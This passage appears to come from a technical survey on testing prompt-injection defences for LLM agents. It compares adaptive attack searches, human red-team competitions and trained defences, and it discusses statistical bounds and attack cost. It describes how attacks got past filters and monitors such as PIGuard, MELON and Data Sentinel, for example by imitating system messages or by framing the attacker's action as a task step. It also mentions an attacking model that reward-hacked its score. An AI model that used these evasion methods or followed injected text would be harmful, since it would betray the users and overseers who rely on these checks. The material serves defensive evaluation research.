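On every model, Progent was hardly more vulnerable to AutoDojo than to the static attack. But the search for attacks ran against a modified version of Progent. To save money, the AutoDojo paper used a different, open-weight model to write and update Progent's rules during the search, and restored the published configuration only for the final measurement. It calls the resulting attack success rates a lower bound. Progent also made the agent nearly useless on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, the defended agent completed 6.7% of tasks, and AutoDojo still succeeded in 12.7% of cases.

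DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions, but it uses an LLM during the run to judge whether text in a tool result conflicts with the user's task. AutoDojo raised the ASR against DRIFT on every model and more than doubled it on most. CaMeL and ROPE track where each value came from, and AutoDojo never raised the ASR against either by more than about one percentage point. All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel setting, which includes the attack that only needs to get a sentence into the agent's final answer. Several of ROPE's developers also built AutoDojo, so ROPE's results would be more convincing if they came from an independent team.

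AutoDojo does not find the best available attack. Doubling the rounds from six to twelve raised the ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Giving the optimiser the reason each attempt had failed, along with its PIGuard score, lowered the ASR to 23.4%. The optimiser had started to write texts that passed the filter but no longer made the agent carry out the attack. An ideal attacker's ASR would not have fallen, because it could have ignored the extra information.

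### Tasks that leave more to the content

*AutoDojo* also groups user requests by how much they leave open. A fully specified request names the action and its details, as when a user gives her new address and asks the agent to update her account. Other requests, such as one to pay the bill in a file, name the action but leave a detail to outside content. The most open requests leave even the action to that content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

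Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request was fully specified, 31.1% when it left a detail open and 54.2% when it left the action open. The static attack showed the same pattern on the undefended agent, succeeding in 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5% of these cases. PIGuard reduced the static rate to zero in every group, so the difference reappeared only when the attack adapted.

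The figures for open actions come from only 24 cases built from four user requests. AutoDojo reports a similar pattern in two of AgentDyn's three settings. The exception was the daily life setting, where the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent was highly vulnerable whatever the request.

Defences that limit actions mostly avoided the pattern, because their rules for an open request often allowed only reading. Progent was an exception. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against it in 5 of the 24 open-action cases (20.8%), compared with 4.6% overall.

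### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

AutoDojo estimates what an attacker with little information and a small budget can achieve. Other researchers have asked whether a determined attacker can break a defence at all. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

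Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) then attacked twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, the team used 80 cases from the office, Slack and travel settings, with a search limit of 800 queries per case. The static rates below come from their own runs of AgentDojo's fixed attack.

| Class | Defence | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
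|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have distinguished these defences. The search found the undefended agent vulnerable in 75% of cases.

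**Prompting.** Spotlighting marks untrusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Both are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's task. The search found texts that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task, so emphasising the task gave little protection. A third defence, RPO, uses a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning broke it with an ASR of 98%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting makes a model no more robust than it is undefended. Their GPT-5 Mini results do not quite fit this conclusion, since Spotlighting lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

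MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive search reached 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, which is also trained to resist injection, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Many of the successful texts imitated messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of these defences with results from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones. Those classifiers became robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only to the kinds of attack used in training.

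**Filtering.** The four filters are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The search attack used each detector's verdict and confidence score to produce texts that looked like routine business notes. A stricter detector could catch more of these texts but would also block more harmless ones. PIGuard resisted the attack best, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it already reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

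**Secret knowledge.** These defences rely on a test that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker found texts that still let the model repeat the key but changed the main task by redefining its terms. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

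MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the tool results rather than the user. This method detects only injections that have the same effect whatever the user asked for.

Without any information about MELON, the search attack reached an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B because some of its texts happened to work only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the attacker wrote texts designed to take effect only under the real request, and the ASR rose to 95%. The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense", but the attacker controlled the condition on which its detection depends. Keeping the design secret would have made little difference, since the attack usually worked without knowledge of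 it.

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or other systems that plan before reading. In most of their 80 cases, the planted text could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed by construction. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

Their results also differ widely from *AutoDojo*'s for the same defence. Against PIGuard, their search reached 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *AutoDojo* reached 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different models, tasks, budgets and feedback, so the figures don't contradict each other.

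### Search compared with people

More than 500 people entered Nasr and colleagues' competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded on every one.

This comparison favours the people, because many worked independently on each challenge while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect restarting the search several times to help it considerably. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

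Even so, the human competitors found successful attacks in nine combinations where the automated search had found none, without being told about the defences. A failed automated search therefore did not mean that no attack existed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies hire human attackers and give them the details of every defence, and that researchers try to break their own defences by hand.

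### Errors in scoring

An adaptive attack optimises its score, which may not measure real success. While testing StruQ, Nasr and colleagues at one point let the attacking model choose both the attack text and the target output. The model learned to repeat a string many times, which makes a language model likely to continue with the same string. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, raised the score but gave no information about StruQ.

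An attack optimised against a grader's verdict on whether an output is harmful may fool the grader instead of the agent. LLM graders are particularly vulnerable to this because they are models themselves. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their reported attacks by hand. AgentDojo's fixed checks avoid most of this problem for agents, but they can also be wrong, and human judges had to settle some disputed submissions in the competition.

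An unreliable grader does less harm if it only guides the search. In Nasr and colleagues' search attack, an LLM rated each candidate, but the environment determined whether the attack had succeeded. A bad rating could misdirect the search and make the defence look stronger than it was, but it could not cause a failed attack to be counted as a success.

Other errors make attacks look less successful than they are. The Protect AI detector sometimes mistook the secret an attack was supposed to steal for an attack and deleted it. Nasr and colleagues excluded those cases, since counting them would have credited the detector with resisting attacks that could not have worked. The office tasks that AutoDojo left out pose a similar problem. If an agent is too weak to complete any task, it will also fail at the one an attacker injects.

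### Defences trained against adaptive attackers

Some developers have responded by training models on attacks that another model generates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present one such defence, RETA, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They argue that earlier defences check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how it looks by rewording it. RETA trains the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite.

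An attacking model tends to repeat the first strategy that works, so automatically generated attacks alone are not enough to train a defender. When He and colleagues added such attacks to the training data in a pilot test, the attack success rate for an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore keeps a catalogue of known strategies and gives the attacking model extra reward for successful attacks that the catalogue does not cover. The defender then trains on the collected attacks and is rewarded for refusing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and giving sound reasons for its actions.

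He et al. tested the defence RETA with six black-box adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 2.92% with RETA, 12.5% with MetaSecAlign's training and 32.1% without a defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.75%, 5.0% and 14.2%, respectively. The strongest attack on Qwen3-4B with RETA succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). He et al. chose these cases because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, so the test was harder than a random sample would have been.

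These results show a clear improvement under equal conditions, but the attacks were weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose search broke undefended models in 75% to 100% of cases and MetaSecAlign in 96%. The models differ in size, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the weaker attacks succeeded only a third of the time with no defence present, which leaves room for a much stronger attack.

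In some of RETA's failed runs, the agent correctly stated that the planted request was untrusted but then carried it out. In others, it refused to use information that the user's task required. On Qwen3-4B, RETA completed fewer user tasks under adaptive attack than MetaSecAlign, 55.8% compared with 69.2%.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the defender together, so that each keeps facing new versions of the other. The attacker can plant text at several points in one task and revise later texts based on the agent's responses to earlier ones. Over 1,187 adaptive cases, CoER reduced the attack success rate against a Qwen3.5-9B agent from 41.3% to 0.2%. The share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

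Joint training alone reduced the attack success rate to 25.8%. The rest of the improvement came from a final stage in which the agent learned from demonstrations of stronger models completing tasks safely while the trained attackers tried to hijack them.

CoER comes closer than RETA to the kind of training that worked for image classifiers, because its attacker practises against the current defender, while RETA's practises against an undefended model. However, the attacker in CoER's main test had fixed weights, so it could revise its texts during a task but could not learn over many tasks what worked against the finished defence. The AutoDojo paper says that its search would be rerun against any newly trained detector. The published figures don't show how CoER or RETA would fare against that, or against a few hundred people competing for prize money. Both were tested on attacks chosen by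 their own developers, as were the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

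## What follows when no attack succeeds

One successful attack refutes the claim that a defence stops every attack, but failed attacks don't prove it, because a text nobody has tried might still succeed. A long period without incidents doesn't prove it either, because a capable attacker may not have tried yet. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) examines what this asymmetry means for the advice security experts give.

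### Claims that no observation can refute

If a system suffers a bad outcome, such as a leaked file, that disproves the claim that it never will, but no observation can prove the claim, because it depends on everything that will ever happen to the system.

Herley distinguishes two claims about a protective measure X. The first is that X is sufficient, meaning that every system with X is secure. A single breach of such a system refutes it. The second is that X is necessary, meaning that every system without X is insecure. Refuting this would require a system that lacks X and is known to be secure, which nobody can produce. For example, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who considers such passwords insecure can reply that he has been lucky so far, and could say the same after fifty years.

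Both kinds of claim appear in the debate about agents. "No agent can safely read strangers' email and also hold a sending tool" is a necessity claim, and no amount of trouble-free use would refute it. "Running CaMeL in each agent keeps untrusted text from changing what the system does" is a sufficiency claim. Peters-Gill and colleagues refuted it with one demonstration, in which text from a database added a step to another agent's plan.

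Formal proofs establish sufficiency, and Herley distinguishes two kinds of assumption behind them. If a proof assumes that attackers cannot do something, such as edit the user's contacts, the first attacker who does it shows that the assumption was wrong. If it assumes that attackers can do something, such as learn the design of the defence, no observation can show that the assumption was too pessimistic. The premises of an architectural argument are mostly claims about what attackers cannot do, so testers can try to disprove them.

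Nobody can refute a necessity claim, so new evidence can add a protective measure to the list but never remove one. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley's lecture on the same subject, illustrates the result with the advice to choose random passwords and never reuse them. Following that advice for 100 accounts, with 40 random bits per password, means memorising 4,000 bits for the passwords and 524 more to match them to accounts, which is equivalent to learning 1,361 digits of pi.

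Agent defences can accumulate in the same way, and each can reduce the agent's utility. When Narisetty and colleagues added Progent to a small agent, the share of Slack tasks it completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. A developer who adds a layer after every published attack may end up with an agent that does very little, and no test could show that any layer was unnecessary.

Developers still have to choose a defence. Herley argues that even the weaker claim "X improves security" is unfalsifiable, just like the claim that X is necessary. But his argument applies only to claims without a time limit. A one-month test with fifty paid testers who know the design could falsify the prediction that they will get a file out of the agent, or the prediction that they won't. Developers can use such predictions to compare designs, as long as nobody treats them as promises about later attackers.

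*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples. It draws on Karl Popper's view that science advances by falsification and Imre Lakatos's view that even mathematical theorems improve through attempts to refute them. The work on communicating agents followed this pattern. The counterexample exposed an unstated premise that an agent's caller passes on only the user's instructions. The repaired design enforces that premise.

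### Zero successes in n trials

Statistics can put a limit on how often the tested kind of attack succeeds. Suppose that each of n independent cases has the same probability p of a successful attack. The probability of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero successes in 100 cases therefore give an upper bound of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 give about 0.3%.

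The difficult part is deciding what counts as an independent case. In the banking test of RANDORI, the agent built on LLMbda, two of the three models resisted the attack in all 141 attacked runs where the planned program could have carried it out. These runs were three repetitions of 47 pairs of user task and attack. Repeating a pair with the same model and text adds little information, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again on the same task. Using n = 141 would give an upper bound of 2.1%, but only by treating the repetitions as independent.

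Garby and colleagues therefore count pairs and report a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. When all n cases resist, the interval's lower end is n/(n + 1.96²). For 47 pairs this is 47/50.84, or 92.4%, so the result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 7.6%. The 3/n rule gives a lower figure, 6.4%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% error on one side, while the interval divides it between two.

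There may be even fewer than 47 independent cases, because the pairs combine at most 16 user tasks with nine attacks. If the outcome depended entirely on which attack was used, there would be only nine, and the upper bound would rise to 28%.

These bounds also apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Let p(x) be the probability that text x succeeds, and let D be the process by which the testers obtained their texts. The test limits the average

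E[p(x)] for x drawn from D,

whereas the attacker looks for the text with the largest p(x). Suppose that one text in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 texts drawn at random would find no success about 90% of the time, and would correctly conclude that the average rate is below 0.3%. An attacker who found the one working text would succeed every time, and could send it to every user of the product.

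Repetition helps an attacker even without such a text. If each attempt had a 6.2% chance of success, which is the exact upper bound for 47 cases, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 47% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded in 99% of cases within a hundred attempts, so some cases were evidently much harder than others. A test with one attempt per case would still have missed most of the cases in which the attacker could succeed with more attempts.

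### Attacks written for another system

Many failed attacks are weaker evidence for a defence if they were written for a different target. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a defence that splits an email assistant into two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader opens the emails and can only store a summary. The actor can send email but sees only the stored summary. Both run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

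The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge whose contestants made 461,640 submissions against email assistants running older models. Cheng and Tsao kept 22,899 distinct texts that had succeeded in the first phase and tried them on an undefended OpenClaw agent with GPT-5-mini. Only 649 succeeded, and these became the test set for the defences.

With the split alone, two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) still led to an unauthorised email. The reader could not have sent either email, because the platform gave it no sending tool. But the reader's summary depends on the attacker's text, and the actor, which holds the tool, is a language model that decides what to do after reading that summary. The attacker can therefore still influence the actor, as with the hints in Twin Agent. The isolation is a hard constraint only on the reader, although Cheng and Tsao describe it as one that no injection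 can override.

When the reader also had to write its summary as a structured record, with fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items, none of the 649 attacks succeeded. Cheng and Tsao credit the format with stopping the last two attacks. A change from two successes to none is too small to establish that, since both might have failed on a second run without the format. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the structured summaries, and in those cases the outcome depended on how the actor responded to it.

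Their comparison with the undefended agent has a similar weakness. They report that isolation alone performed 323 times better than a baseline with a 100% attack success rate. The baseline is 100% because they kept only the attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended agent, and some of those would probably fail if repeated. A fair control would rerun all 649 attacks on that agent.

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.5% for the full defence against attacks like these. But the contestants were not trying to write a text that would survive a summary and then influence a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks adapted to this design. They also did not try the 22,250 texts that had failed against the single agent, some of which might succeed against two.

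### One attempt to adapt

Testers may adapt their attacks to a defence but still search very little, as Liang, Hu and colleagues did when they tested their own defence in *SIEVE*. Before the agent starts, SIEVE uses a language model to draw up a graph of the tool calls that the user's request should require and the source of each argument. Code approves calls that match the graph exactly. All others go to a second check, which combines four scores into one. A call that scores at least 0.8 goes ahead, a call that scores 0.5 or less is blocked, and anything in between goes to the user.

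Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark in which many tasks depend on what the agent reads. Of its 320 attacks, 33.1% succeeded against the undefended agent and 5.94% against SIEVE. For the adaptive test, an attacking model rewrote each injection once, using the user's task, the scoring policy and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original attack. The overall success rate rose to 7.5%, and the rate for the most effective of the eight attack types rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

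Liang and colleagues conclude that the degradation was limited. Successful attacks rose from 19 to 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The more serious problem is that the attacker had a great deal of information about the defence but got no feedback on its rewrites, so it could not tell which to discard and which to improve. The searches described earlier made most of their progress by using feedback to make those choices.

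The attacker could also change only the injection's wording. Its location and the action it requested were fixed, although both mattered a great deal. In the standard test, three of the eight attack types never succeeded, while 17 of the 19 successes came from three others, which put the injection in a handoff from another party, a reusable skill or a workflow. A real attacker with access to those places would concentrate on them, so the highest success rate for any attack type is more relevant than the average.

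Liang and colleagues examined all 19 successes and found that they occurred because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with an outsider. The attacker didn't need to improve the wording, because SIEVE had no genuine version of the event to compare with the altered one.

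SIEVE's formula is another reason to expect a stronger search to succeed more often. One of the four scores, with a weight of 0.7, is a language model's judgement of whether the call is necessary for the task. The model's input includes the run's history, which can contain the attacker's text. If an attacker could push this score to its maximum of 1, the total would be at least 0.7, so SIEVE could no longer block the call outright. The other three scores would then need to add only 0.1 of their possible 0.3 for SIEVE to allow the call without asking the user.

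### A weak attack or a strong defence

Narisetty and colleagues aimed an adaptive attack at the language model that can widen Progent's rules, a particular weakness in that defence. The attack presented the harmful action to the model as routine, and it failed. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security vendor that builds products on the same kind of defence, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

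They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and as the writer of the rules. The test covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and they ran everything three times. The attack success rates were:

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
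| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office results can't show whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack worked there even without a defence. In a run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding the office setting, the three averages would be 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

An attack designed to beat Progent should not do worse against it than a standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that rewording the instruction to look harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less forceful to the agent, which would then have followed it less often whatever the rules allowed. They did not run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have tested this explanation. If the attack had succeeded there about as often as the standard one, the low rate with Progent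 would be evidence for the defence, but a success rate of only 5% would mean that the attack was weak even without Progent.

The averages also hide a difference between settings. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded in 3.7% of runs, compared with 1.9% for the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues call this change smaller than one standard deviation, but the 1.8-point difference exceeds both deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3). However, small deviations mean only that the same few cases gave similar results three times. The difference is only about eight successes in 216 runs instead of four, which doesn't show that the attack found a way past the rules.

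Narisetty and colleagues say that their result applies only to the attacks they tried, and that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They name two attacks they did not try, one optimised with gradients and one that uses only the tools Progent permits. The second matters more for the architectural argument, because Progent's guarantee does not exclude it.

### Controls, budgets and outsiders

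How much a failed attack should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to fail anyway. Let R mean that a defence withstands every attacker within some stated limits, B that it does not, and N that the test found no successful attack. Bayes's rule gives

odds of R after the test = odds of R before it × P(N given R) / P(N given B).

P(N given R) is 1, so how much the odds change depends only on P(N given B), the probability that the test would miss an existing weakness. When AgentDojo's fixed attack fails against a defended GPT-5 Mini, this probability is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, because the same attack never worked on the undefended agent either.

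In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, people broke all 29 combinations of task, model and defence, and the automated search missed 31% of them. If that rate carried over to a new defence, a failed search would multiply the odds that the defence was robust by about 3.2, raising a one-in-ten chance to about one in four. The rate may not carry over, since a new defence can defeat a search method in a new way, but the calculation shows why testers need to run the same attack on a system they know can be broken.

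*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an informative result. Before each tool call, its defence reruns the agent on tool results that a model has rewritten to turn any commands into descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the proposed call no longer appears in the rerun, the defence blocks it.

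For the test, they adapted Nasr and colleagues' search attack. The attacker received a description of the defence and saw which calls it had blocked. On 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rates after 200 and 500 queries per case were:

| Defence | Static attack | 200 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
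| MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The other three defences serve as controls, because the same attacker broke each of them in a substantial share of cases. The larger budget also rules out the simple explanation that the rate was low because the search stopped just short of success. He, Zhu and colleagues inspected the attacker's texts and found some that tried to influence the rewriting and judging steps directly, so the attacker had not overlooked those steps.

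Four successes in 61 cases give a Wilson interval from about 3% to 16%, so the true success rate is still uncertain. A rate that has levelled off shows only that this search is no longer finding better attacks. Scores can still rise late, as they did against Data Sentinel, and a different method may do better.

Comparing the controls with earlier results gives a rough measure of the attacker's strength. Against MetaSecAlign, this search succeeded in 24.6% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. Against PIGuard with Gemini, this search reached at most 57.4% and theirs reached 71%. The two teams used different cases and budgets, but the gap suggests that AttriGuard has not yet been tested against the strongest known attack.

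He, Zhu and colleagues do not claim that AttriGuard is provably robust. They excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because the harm was only in the text or because the user had handed the decision to content that the attacker could edit. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, so the visit looked like a reasonable part of the user's task.

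The designers of the defence ran this test themselves. Outsiders have no stake in the defence's success and may have ideas that its designers don't. But if outsiders find nothing, that is evidence only if they made a serious attempt. The organisers can check this by secretly including an agent with a known weakness. If nobody finds it, the failure to find other weaknesses means little.

### Testing the premises directly

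An argument from design allows a different kind of test. If the argument depends on a list of premises, evaluators can try to make each one false, without first having to persuade a model of anything. Narisetty and colleagues' proposed protocol for testing such defences includes several attacks of this kind, such as forging the origin of data, misleading the user who approves actions and looking for side channels. The premises discussed in earlier sections suggest these tests:

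| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
| Every consequential action passes the check | Attempt the forbidden action through each tool, including indirect routes such as calendar invitations |
| Every data source has the right label | Place a recognisable value in each source and inspect its label where it leaves the system |
| Labels follow values through every operation | Run the same program on two inputs that differ only in the protected data, and compare what an outsider sees |
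| No model makes the security decision | Replace each model's answer with the most permissive one |
| Labels survive calls between agents | Pass an untrusted value into another agent's instructions |
| Users check what they approve | Include some wrong requests and count how many users approve |

The banking benchmark missed CaMeL's flaw with untaken branches. The third test would have found it, because the leaking program emails the outsider only when the balance is high.

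Evaluators can also set the quarantined model's outputs themselves. A design like CaMeL is meant to protect against an attacker who completely controls that model, so its protection should hold whatever the model returns. To test this for the reminder to Bob, the evaluator can replace the address extracted from his email with an attacker's, without having to find an email that makes the model return it. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter should then ask the user or refuse to send the message.

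LLMbda makes such a test easy to set up because its interpreter treats the model as a replaceable function, which Garby and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle takes the conversation so far and the request number, and returns a response. It normally calls a real model, but an evaluator can substitute a short script that returns hostile answers. The script can also keep the answers fixed while the evaluator changes the untrusted data, so any difference between two runs must come from the program and not from the model's randomness.

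The test removes the main uncertainty in the studies above. When an injected email fails, the model may have ignored it, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the office tasks, leaving the enforcement nothing to stop. The test starts with the hostile output already in place, so the model's caution cannot explain why the action doesn't happen. If the quarantined model can return only yes or no, the evaluator can cover every case by trying both answers. If it can return free text but the check depends only on the label, one hostile value can stand for all others that take the same path through the code.

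If a forbidden action occurs in a test that fixes a model's output, enforcement alone doesn't prevent that action. The test doesn't show that an attacker could make the real model produce that output, which has to be tested with ordinary attacks. For example, an evaluator could make Progent's rule-writing model permit a payment to a stranger. The code would then correctly allow the payment, confirming that protection depends on the model's judgement. Shim and colleagues ran the same kind of test on FlowSeal by fixing its checker's output at SAFE.

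In the OpenClaw design, evaluators could write the reader's summary by hand and give it to the actor. Because the actor is a language model, the result would again depend on the wording, and evaluators would need to search for summaries that make the attack succeed. But they could search at the point where the attacker's influence reaches the sending tool, instead of hoping that an email written for another system still works after the reader summarises it.

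These tests cover only the premises that somebody has thought to write down. For example, the need for labels between agents became clear only after Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents. Evaluators who test every listed premise therefore still need attackers who are not limited to the list.

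## What can be said about attack cost before testing

An attack that is possible may still be too expensive for most attackers. Developers therefore make claims about cost as well as possibility, sometimes before anybody has attacked the system. To state such a claim exactly, let A be the set of all attacks on a system, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Let cost(a) be what attack a takes in queries, money, time or skill, and let s(a) be its probability of success. The attack cost for a chosen probability q is then

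C(q) = min { cost(a) : a is in A and s(a) ≥ q }.

If some attack reaches probability q for $50, then C(q) is at most $50. If the cheapest attack anyone has found costs $5,000, C(q) is at most $5,000, and somebody may find a cheaper one next week. Testing can lower the known upper bound on attack cost but can never raise it. A lower bound, or floor, is a statement about every attack in A:

for every a in A, if s(a) ≥ q, then cost(a) ≥ c.

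This has the same form as an architectural argument, and it likewise needs reasoning that covers attacks nobody has tried.

### Work factor and key length

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to get around a protection mechanism. A designer should compare it with the attacker's resources. Sometimes it is easy to calculate. For example, there are 26⁴, or 456,976, four-letter passwords. Someone typing each one at a terminal may give up, but a computer that tries a million per second finishes in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers, because attackers often get past a mechanism by finding an error in its implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take.

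Cryptographic keys are the best-known case where the work an attack requires can be calculated in advance. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. This is an upper bound, because trying every key always succeeds. Cryptographers treat it as roughly a lower bound too, because decades of public attempts to break the standard ciphers have produced no practical shortcut. They extend this confidence to whole protocols through reductions, which are proofs that any efficient attack on the protocol would give an efficient attack on the cipher.

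Most agent defences don't rest on a comparable hard problem. To get past a detector, or a model trained to resist injection, an attacker has to find a text that makes a neural network respond in the wrong way. There are far more possible texts than 128-bit keys, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of work for the attacker, because nobody knows how many of those texts succeed. An attacker can also use the model's response to improve a text that nearly works, whereas a key with one wrong bit usually produces nonsense. Nobody has proved that finding a working text is hard, or shown by reduction that it is at least as hard as a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

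Cryptography can set a minimum difficulty for attacking a single step of an agent system. If a monitor accepts payment orders only with the user's digital signature, forging an order is as hard as breaking the signature scheme, though tricking the user into signing one may be much easier.

### Claims a design can support

A developer can still say some things about cost from the design alone.

| Claim | What follows about cost | What remains unknown |
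|---|---|---|
| An action is impossible, given the premises | No budget is enough while the premises hold | The cost of making a premise false |
| Every attack must include a named step | The attack costs at least as much as the step | The price of the step |
| Each run leaks at most b bits, or allows at most m attempts | The attack takes a minimum number of runs | How fast an attacker can get runs |

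In the reminder to Bob, a policy that requires a trusted recipient prevents the message from being diverted, however much effort the attacker makes, as long as the policy's premises hold. The difficulty of the attack is therefore that of the easiest way to make a premise false, such as getting a new address into the user's contacts or finding a tool that sends mail without passing the check. Making one of these routes harder doesn't help if another stays easy.

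If the policy also lets the user approve new recipients, a diversion that stays within the premises must include either her approval or a change to her contacts. Inspecting the code can establish this without testing, but not how often she would approve a wrong address. Foerster and colleagues' ranking of attacks on computer-use agents has the same limit. They worked out that a fraudulent transfer needs at least two consistent deceptions, but one doctored page might supply both, so two deceptions need not take twice as much effort as one.

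### A 20-bit secret

Caps on leakage make it possible to calculate more precisely how many runs an attack needs. Suppose an agent makes a payment only when the request includes a random 20-bit code. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes, so an attacker who can only guess, once per run, needs at most that many runs and about half as many on average.

Suppose that a flaw lets the attacker pick one bit of the code in each run and learn its value, for instance because the agent stops when that bit is 1. Twenty runs then reveal the whole code. The retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter could leak bits this way.

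The same reasoning gives a floor for any secret of L random bits. If each run shows the attacker at most 2ᵇ different outcomes, r runs show at most 2ᵇʳ different sequences of outcomes. The attacker can attach one best guess to each sequence, and any given guess matches the secret with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Therefore

P(correct guess after r runs) ≤ 2ᵇʳ⁻ᴸ.

For the 20-bit code and one bit per run, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024 after ten runs and one half after 19. This bound holds however cleverly the attacker chooses each run, but only if b includes everything the attacker can see. If the agent's response time also varies with the code, b is larger than the developer thinks.

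The floor can also be far below the number of runs an attacker needs. A guess has two outcomes, right or wrong, so the formula gives the attacker who can only guess the same floor of 20 runs. That attacker actually needs hundreds of thousands, because each wrong guess rules out only one code.

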